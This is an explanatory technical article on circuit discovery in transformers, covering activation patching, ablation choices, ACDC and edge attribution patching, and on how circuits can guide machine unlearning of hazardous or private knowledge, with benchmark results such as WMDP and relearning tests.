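# Circuit discovery in neural networks and its use for targeted unlearning and transparency

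## What a circuit is and what unlearning tries to do

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that causes a particular behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or recalling the year of an event. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. In machine unlearning, a separate field, researchers try to remove something from a trained model, such as a person's private data or knowledge useful for building a weapon, without retraining the model from scratch or harming its other abilities. Some recent unlearning methods use circuits to decide which parts of a model to change.

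### How a transformer computes

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps in a way that later circuit research relies on. Each position carries a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer takes this sum as input and adds its output back to it, so the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

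Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer contains many attention heads working in parallel, and heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, mixes the information there according to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's sum. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. Earlier research, which Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, draw on, treats MLP layers as a kind of memory: a certain pattern in the input triggers the layer to add a vector that promotes a particular concept. Slightly simplified from *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), the update at position $i$ is

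$$z_i' = z_i + \sum_h H_h(z_i;\, z_1,\dots,z_i), \qquad z_i'' = z_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(z_i')$$

where $z_i$ is the residual stream at that position and $H_h$ is the output of head $h$.

Circuits can be studied because every part adds its output to the same sum. The input to a late part is therefore made up of separate terms, one from each earlier part, and a researcher can alter one term without changing the others. Two parts can also interact across many layers, since information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

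The "induction heads" that Elhage and colleagues found in very small transformers are a good first example. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position. A head in the second layer gives a high weight to the position whose previous token matches the current token, "Mrs", and copies the token there, "Dalloway", into the prediction. Neither head can do this alone, and induction heads form only in models with at least two attention layers.

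A model's computational graph has the model's parts as nodes, with an edge wherever one part's output enters a later part's input. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), an unlearning method for language models that recommend products, uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method tested on hazardous and toxic material, splits each head further into its query, key and value matrices. To edit Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, *CLUE* works with seven weight matrices in each of 32 layers, or 224 in all. It calls these units "neurons", a word that elsewhere means something much smaller, so "component" is the safer name for any unit that a researcher can intervene on.

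### What makes a subgraph a circuit

In the notation of Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the network is a graph $G = (V, E)$ of nodes and edges, and a circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. Any subgraph at all would satisfy that much. The further condition is causal: the circuit has to be the part that produces the behaviour, with the rest of the network largely irrelevant to it. The *CLUE* paper by Chen and colleagues states the search as an optimisation problem:

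$$\arg\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\big[D\big(p_G(y|x)\,\|\,p_C(y|x)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge s$$

Here $T$ is a set of inputs that bring out the behaviour, $p_G$ is the full model's distribution over outputs, and $p_C$ is the distribution when only the circuit runs normally and everything outside it is ablated (switched off). $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $s$ is the share of the graph that the circuit must leave out. With $s = 0.95$, the circuit may keep at most 5% of the graph. People usually describe the goal as finding the smallest subgraph that still reproduces the behaviour. The formula instead fixes the size and finds the closest match, but raising $s$ until the match breaks down also identifies the smallest subgraph.

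A circuit defined this way depends on the examples as well as the model, so a different choice of $T$ can give a different circuit. It also depends on what "switched off" means, since an ablated output can be set to zero, an average, or a value from another input. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Trying every subgraph is impractical because a graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ sets of edges. Practical methods estimate how much each edge matters, often by activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run of the model with the value from another.

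### The unlearning problem

Unlearning starts by splitting the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the target as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. By that definition, the ideal method is to discard the model and train a new one without the forget set.

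For a large language model this is rarely affordable. Pretraining takes enormous computing power, and every new deletion request would call for another run. Someone would also have to find all the relevant text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call filtering dangerous knowledge out of the data and pretraining again impractical, given the size of the datasets. So most methods are approximate: they start from the trained model and adjust its weights. The usual objective adds two losses,

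$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda$ for how much the retain set counts. The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss on retained examples. The two terms can pull the same weights in opposite directions, and much of the case for circuit-based methods rests on that conflict.

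Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent (GA) runs training in reverse and changes the weights so that the model's error on the forget set goes up. The error has no upper limit, so nothing tells the procedure to stop. Zhang and colleagues found that GA used alone soon drove the model's general usefulness to zero and its answers into gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), also makes the original answers less likely but pushes more weakly as forgetting proceeds:

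$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The ratio $r$ is the current model's probability of giving the original answer divided by the starting model's, and $\beta$ is a setting. The gradient of this loss is the GA gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets less than a fifth of the gradient it would get under GA. Preference optimisation (PO), in the sense common in unlearning papers, trains the model towards a substitute answer such as "I don't know".

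Zhang and colleagues compared such losses on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. A model learns about these authors in a short extra round of training (fine-tuning), so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set and use the resulting model as the ideal reference. GA-based methods struggled to forget even 10% of the data, while NPO combined with a retain loss gave reasonable results when forgetting 50%.

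### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Nobody has such a reference model for knowledge that came from pretraining, so researchers use tests instead. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 four-choice questions on precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions leave out the dangerous knowledge itself so that the test does not spread it. A model that only guesses scores 25%. Researchers commonly measure collateral damage with MMLU, another four-choice test, which has roughly 14,000 questions across 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law (*ICCU*, 2026). Successful unlearning should lower the WMDP score to about 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

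Li and colleagues also proposed a method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). On hazardous text it pushes the model's internal activations towards a fixed random direction, and on ordinary text it holds them near their original values. They compared it with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B (scores in per cent):

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
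| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |

RMU caused large losses near the forgotten material, so the one-point drop in its MMLU average makes it look closer to ideal than it is. Li and colleagues report that accuracy dropped greatly in virology and computer security, the two subjects nearest to that material, but held up in college biology and college computer science. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so large losses in a few of them barely change the average. If two equally weighted subjects lose 30 points each, the average falls by about one point.

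A low WMDP score shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. Li and colleagues had some evidence that it was gone. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations, recovered the answers only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak, tried on one question from each field, broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps but had not broken the unlearned one after 2,500. Still, RMU had changed weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

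Deeb and Roger made the distinction exact. If unlearning has removed a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ should carry no information about the correct answer $Y$. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta); Y)$ is zero. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they used a relearning test, which checks whether knowledge comes back after a little more training. They unlearned a set of mutually independent facts in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. Since the first group gives no clue to the second, correct answers on the second group must come from information still in the weights.

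For knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested, including RMU, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Guessing accounts for part of that percentage. If the original score were 65%, a model with no knowledge left would still show a "recovery" of 38%, but 88% is far above anything guessing could produce. Facts that a model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning seemed harder to recover, which is a reason to be wary of robustness results from benchmarks like TOFU.

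Relearning tests can mislead in the other direction too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU started near chance on the forget set and regained 27.8 percentage points of accuracy, which looks like hidden knowledge resurfacing. The same model unlearned with GA regained 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. GA had damaged the model's general ability, and the extra training partly restored it. A relearning score is therefore hard to interpret without a retain score.

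It is less clear why the knowledge returns so easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that existing methods mostly alter the few directions along which the model's internal representations vary most, and that further training easily restores these directions. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort methods by depth, from suppressing an answer, to weakening the internal representation, to true forgetting, which they equate with matching a retrained model. None of the methods they surveyed achieved true forgetting, which they consider necessary for hazardous knowledge.

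### Two claims about changing only a circuit

Most of the losses above can update every weight in the model. Localization restricts the update to components or weights chosen beforehand, and circuit-based unlearning uses a circuit to choose them.

One argument for limiting unlearning to a circuit is that it does less damage to the model's other abilities. *CLUE* gives the example of a forget set of harmful material and a retain set that exercises sentiment recognition. Updating every "important" component may change some that serve only sentiment recognition, while a method that can tell the components apart would spare them. This depends on the knowledge being in separable components, and Shankar and colleagues argue that in large models this assumption holds only approximately. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) offers evidence that separability matters.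 With the data and three unlearning algorithms held fixed, models whose representations overlapped less gave consistently better trade-offs between forgetting and retaining.

Even a good result from circuit-guided unlearning would need to be compared with a control that applies the same update to an equally large set of randomly chosen components. Both versions should be compared at the same degree of forgetting. The control is needed because changing fewer weights may do less harm regardless of which weights they are, and RMU already works by updating only three layers, which were chosen without circuit analysis.

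The other claim is that circuits make unlearning easier to understand. In *CURE*, Chen and colleagues object that existing methods for recommendation models change parameters without identifying which modules hold the information, so nobody can tell whether the update reached them. A circuit at least gives a list of what changed. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on whether the list only records where the edits were made or also explains what each component did, well enough to predict which abilities the edit will remove and whether they will return under further training.

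## How an intervention measures what a component causes

A component can be active during a behaviour without causing it. For example, an attention head may give a high weight to a name and still contribute nothing to the model's prediction of that name. To test whether the head contributes, researchers change its output while the model runs and measure how the prediction changes. The standard technique is activation patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda trace the technique to Pearl's 2001 work on causal mediation, the study of how a cause acts through intermediate steps, and to Vig and colleagues, who applied the idea to language models in 2020. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version they called causal tracing to look for stored facts.

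### Activation patching step by step

The procedure needs two prompts that differ in one respect. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Let the first be the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one. The researcher then runs the model three times:

1. Run it on the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of the two cities.
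3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual.

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose the component is an MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name. The numbers below are invented:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
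|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Patched | 15.5 | 12.5 | 3 |

The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{3-(-3)}{5-(-3)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Repeating the third run for each component shows where in the network the landmark matters.

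Activation patching detects only the components that behave differently on the two prompts. A component that handles English grammar, or that raises the logits of all cities, does the same thing in both runs and scores about 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a different second prompt would locate different components. An Italian translation would show where the model represents the language, and a pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" would show where it selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

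Logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its output to a shared sum. Suppose two components each add 2 to the difference, and only the two cities count as possible answers. The first component raises the difference from −3 to −1, which takes the probability of "Rome" from 5% to 27%. The second raises it from −1 to 1, which takes the probability from 27% to 73%. Measured by probability, the second component's contribution would look about twice as large. Measuring probability can also fail to reveal components that push the model away from the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, corruption had already cut the right answer's probability to 0.03, so a harmful head could barely lower it further. Using probability, they identified only one of the two known harmful heads, but they identified both using logit difference.

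Logit difference can also mislead, because a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. If the damage left both cities equally likely, the example would move from −3 to 0 and score 0.375, though the patch restored nothing about Rome. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying clean values into a corrupted run, as above, is denoising. Noising goes the other way and copies corrupted values into a clean run. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give both as formulas. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the logit difference when the model runs on $a$ with component $M$ set to the value it takes on $a'$:

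$$\text{noising} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\text{denoising} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by measuring how much of the behaviour disappears without the component's clean value. Denoising restores only that value and measures how much of the behaviour returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

The two can differ. In the invented example, noising the same MLP layer might lower the logit difference only from 5 to 4, an eighth of the full gap, because another layer also supplies the landmark's location. The layer would then be largely sufficient but hardly necessary.

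Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit with the opposite pattern. It completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, since "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron alone restores everything, because its saved value already reflects both clean words. A researcher who used only denoising would find the neuron and miss the head that feeds it. (These patterns correspond to OR and AND gates, which some methods use to group components.)

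### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, called zero ablation, but the component may never produce that value. Suppose a head writes between 9 and 11 along some direction, depending on the input, and a later component works properly only with inputs near 10. The head's information lies in that two-unit range, but setting its output to zero shifts the later component's input by about ten, to a value that never occurs in normal use. The resulting damage could make an almost irrelevant head look essential.

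In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, has become a standard test case for circuit methods. Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs.

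Mean ablation removes only information that varies across the inputs used to compute the mean. In the task's sentences one name always appears twice, so averaging over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

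Resample ablation, which is the same operation as noising, replaces the component's value with its value on another input. Each inserted value is one the component produces on a real input, whereas an average may not match any such value. The combination of activations can still be unusual, because the rest of the run comes from a different prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice among these three may change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task.

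Zhang and Nanda measured what happens inside a model when an intervention produces unfamiliar states. They compared swapping one name for another with Meng and colleagues' method of adding large random noise to the embeddings of key words. In GPT-2 small, three late attention heads called "name movers" copy the right name into the prediction. On clean sentences, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping names preserved this pattern but exchanged the two names' roles. After noise, the heads gave one name a weight of 0.26 and the other 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from noise in the input, not zero ablation, but they consider it a warning about any intervention that creates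 unfamiliar states.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component's output stays in the residual stream, so it can change the logits directly. It can also change what a later component reads, and so affect the logits indirectly. Ordinary patching lets all later components respond and measures both effects together. A two-layer network from Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, shows how to separate them:

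$$y = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The output of $f_0$ enters this formula twice. Call it $u$, and replace it with a value $u'$ from another input. The total change in $y$ is

$$\underbrace{(u' - u)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{f_1(x + u') - f_1(x + u)}_{\text{indirect, through } f_1}$$

Path patching replaces $u$ in only one of the two places. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique for attention heads. To measure the route from a head $h$ to a later receiver $r$, they first run the model on the original and the alternative prompt and save the activations. They then run the original prompt with $h$ set to its alternative value and every other head frozen at its original output, and save the input that $r$ receives. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replacing only $r$'s input with the saved one and recomputing everything after $r$. The change in logit difference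 measures the importance of the route. Freezing the other heads blocks indirect routes through them, but the MLP layers are still recomputed, so a "direct" route may pass through an MLP layer.

Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the circuit backwards from the logits. They found the name movers, three heads with a large positive direct effect, and two other heads that made the correct name less likely. They then patched the routes into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name.

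Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of routes and tested the standard two-step account of induction heads. In a small two-layer model, they kept only the routes into the two induction heads that this account requires and fed all the others unrelated text. They scored the account on a scale where 0% means it is as inaccurate as treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it matches the original model's loss on every example. The standard account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they added routes in which first-layer heads pass on information about the current token and made some other changes. The standard account therefore left out much of what the heads were using, even though this is the best-known circuit.

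### When another component takes over

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues switched off all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. The researchers named eight of these heads backup name movers. One of the heads that normally work against the right name also began to support it.

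This kind of self-repair can occur without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports it in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues guessed it was the cause.

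An important component can look unimportant when measured, because backups restore part of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 for the share restored. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference would then appear to add 0.6. This effect is still visible, but the reduction can cause components to be ranked in the wrong order. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads by ordinary noising, the backup name movers got 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14.

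Their remedy is to hold some components downstream of the patched one at their original values, so that they cannot compensate:

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Here $W$ is the set of pinned components. Nobody knows in advance which components to pin, so the method averages over many choices of $W$ and many sets of patched components. With this averaging, the primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The corrected score is better for describing how the intact model works. For unlearning, the uncorrected score also matters, because when a component in a working model is edited, its backups can still respond.

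Components can also have a larger effect together than their separate scores suggest. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda typically found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once gave a peak effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

The choice of corrupted prompt can decide whether a component shows up at all. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence about John and Mary in a store, where John gives milk to someone. The clean prompt has the names in the order "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary":

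| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer and its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

The last prompt changes so much that a strong patching effect would not show whether a component tracks a name, its position or the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring and broad ones for confirming that nothing outside a finished circuit matters.

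However, patching can miss components when the change to the prompt is small. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second mention of the repeated name, patching with logit difference detected one of the three name movers. Almost every variant of the method detected all three when they changed the first two names instead.

Patching also requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, because it matches activations by position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) designs all four of its tasks to meet this requirement. For chains of deduction, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the facts or rules in a prompt while keeping its format and length. The unlearning method CURE replaces items in its recommendation prompts.

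Different corrupted inputs can point to the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several ways of altering repeated sequences in ESM-3, a protein model, and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism. This result covers only one task in one model, so it is still necessary to try several corruptions on a new task.

### Text with no obvious counterpart

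Much of the text that people want a model to unlearn is ordinary prose, which rarely has a natural counterpart that differs in only one respect. A favourable restaurant review could be made unfavourable in many ways, most of which would change its length, vocabulary and subject as well as its sentiment.

Contextual decomposition splits each head's output into an average value and the current input's deviation from it, then tracks both parts through the network using fixed mathematical rules, so it doesn't need to run a second prompt for each example. Murdoch and colleagues devised it in 2018 for an older kind of network, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapted it to transformers. That paper describes the method as needing no manually crafted examples, but in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues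 object that the averages still came from counterfactual examples, such as sentences with swapped names or years.

Nur'aini and colleagues instead take the average over natural texts, with equal numbers from each class so that the baseline isn't biased towards any answer. They also score each head by how far its contribution raises the correct label above the others. The earlier method ranked heads by the size of their contribution, so a head that pushed strongly towards the wrong label could rank highly.

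They tested the result on Indonesian sentiment classification with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the circuit had on average 63 of the model's 512 heads. Mean-ablating those heads cut accuracy by 52.8%, compared with 14.1% for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. With only the circuit's heads active, the model kept 81% of its accuracy, compared with 43% with only the random heads, though guessing would account for part of both figures. Zero ablation gave more erratic results when only the selected heads stayed active, but removing the circuit still reduced accuracy the most on average. The search needed no paired prompts, but the evidence that the heads mattered still came from ablating them.

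*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead of a corrupted prompt. The method computes the gradient of the task loss, which shows how small changes to each weight would affect the model's error, and averages it over several wordings of the same example. A component ranks highly if it accounts for much of the pattern these averaged gradients share across examples. On twelve tasks in two small models, the rankings matched or beat those from attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. But the researchers scored the rankings by replacing the top components' activations with corrupted ones, so they still needed the contrasting prompts that their search had avoided.

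## How search methods turn measurements into a circuit

Activation patching tests one component or edge at a time, but a circuit search has to decide whether each edge in the graph belongs in the circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Most of them lead into its 144 attention heads, because each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input receives the output of every component in earlier layers. Testing an edge requires running the model once per prompt, so testing every edge on 100 prompts would take over three million runs. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million edges, and each run also takes more compute.

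Testing edges separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two edges carry the same information, so that removing either one lowers the logit difference by 0.1 but removing both lowers it by 3. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, here a drop of 2.8. Separate scores omit this interaction, so a search that relied on them might discard both edges.

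### ACDC: deleting edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates what researchers had been doing by hand. It needs a computational graph $G$, a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each prompt and a threshold $\tau$. It then works through the graph as follows:

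1. Start with a copy $H$ of the full graph, with its components ordered from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the value on the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. Delete the edge permanently if
$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \text{ without the edge}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$
4. After the last component, return the edges that remain.

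The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's, and equals zero when they match. Suppose $\tau = 0.01$ and earlier deletions have already produced a divergence of 0.050. ACDC deletes the next edge if that would raise the divergence to 0.054, but not if it would raise it to 0.070. The threshold limits the increase from each deletion but not the total, so a thousand small increases can add up to a large change.

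ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions still in place, so it handles the redundant pair better than separate tests do. Once it deletes the first edge, the second matters, so ACDC keeps it. Which edge survives depends on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order changed their results. This limits the circuit's use for unlearning, because an edit guided by it could miss the other copy of the information.

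In the original test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the metric and the kind of corruption. ACDC also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and in the indirect-object task (completing a sentence with the right one of two names) it found them only at very small thresholds. Makou and colleagues later ran ACDC on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated runs on the same task returned different edges.

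The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Khadka (2026) measured between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per behaviour on GPT-2 small in *MechRL*. These figures are below the number of edges, probably because a component's incoming edges need no test once it has lost every route to the output.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) developed it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, building on an approximation that Nanda had proposed earlier. Let component $u$ send its output to a later component $v$, and let that output be $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching only this edge changes the sum by $z'_u - z_u$. If the change is small, its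 effect on a metric $M$, such as the logit difference, is close to the change multiplied by the gradient:

$$M(\text{edge patched}) - M(\text{clean}) \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

Here $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. If patching lowers that input by 3 units along some direction, and the metric rises by 0.5 per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is −1.5.

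One forward pass on each prompt gives every $z_u$ and $z'_u$. One backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, gives the gradient at every component's input. After that, each edge needs only a multiplication, so the number of model runs does not grow with the number of edges.

EAP's estimates can be poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with true patching effects in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, the two correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, so rough estimates can apparently be enough to pick out the important edges among thousands of others. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the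 Python task.

EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the clean model and itself is zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The same problem can affect individual edges under any metric. Suppose the metric depends on the value $z$ of an edge through $M(z) = \min(z, 1)$, which is flat once $z$ reaches 1. The clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0. Patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the gradient at the clean value is 0, so EAP estimates the effect as $(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$ and ranks an essential edge among the irrelevant ones.

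Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example, five steps from 0 to 3 give the points 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. With more steps the score approaches the true value of −1.

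The example varies the edge's own value, but EAP-IG blends the two prompts' embeddings and recomputes the rest of the model, so the same few runs can score every edge. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which takes about five times as much compute as EAP. The points in between may matter less than you would expect from the formula, because averaging the gradients at just the two ends worked about as well on five of their six tasks. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, since the blended inputs differ from the clean one.

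### From scores to a connected circuit

EAP and EAP-IG produce a score for each edge, and someone still has to choose which edges form the circuit. The simplest rule keeps every edge above a threshold, or the $n$ edges with the highest scores. It can return disconnected pieces. Consider a small graph with these invented scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| B → C | 0.8 |
| A → output | 0.6 |
| Input → A | 0.3 |
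| Input → B | 0.1 |
| C → output | 0.05 |

The top two edges are B → C and A → output. B and A receive nothing from the input, and C does not reach the output, so this circuit computes nothing.

Finding the best connected subgraph exactly is probably intractable. The greedy search that Hanna and colleagues use starts from the output. At each step it considers only edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, and adds the one with the largest absolute score. Ignoring the sign matters because a component that works against the right answer is still part of how the model behaves. In the example, the search adds A → output and then Input → A, which gives a working circuit with two edges. Every component chosen this way leads to the output, but some may receive no input, so a last step removes those.

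Hanna and colleagues compared the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, or how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. In subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared in the last step. EAP had given a low score to an edge that a faithful circuit needs, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

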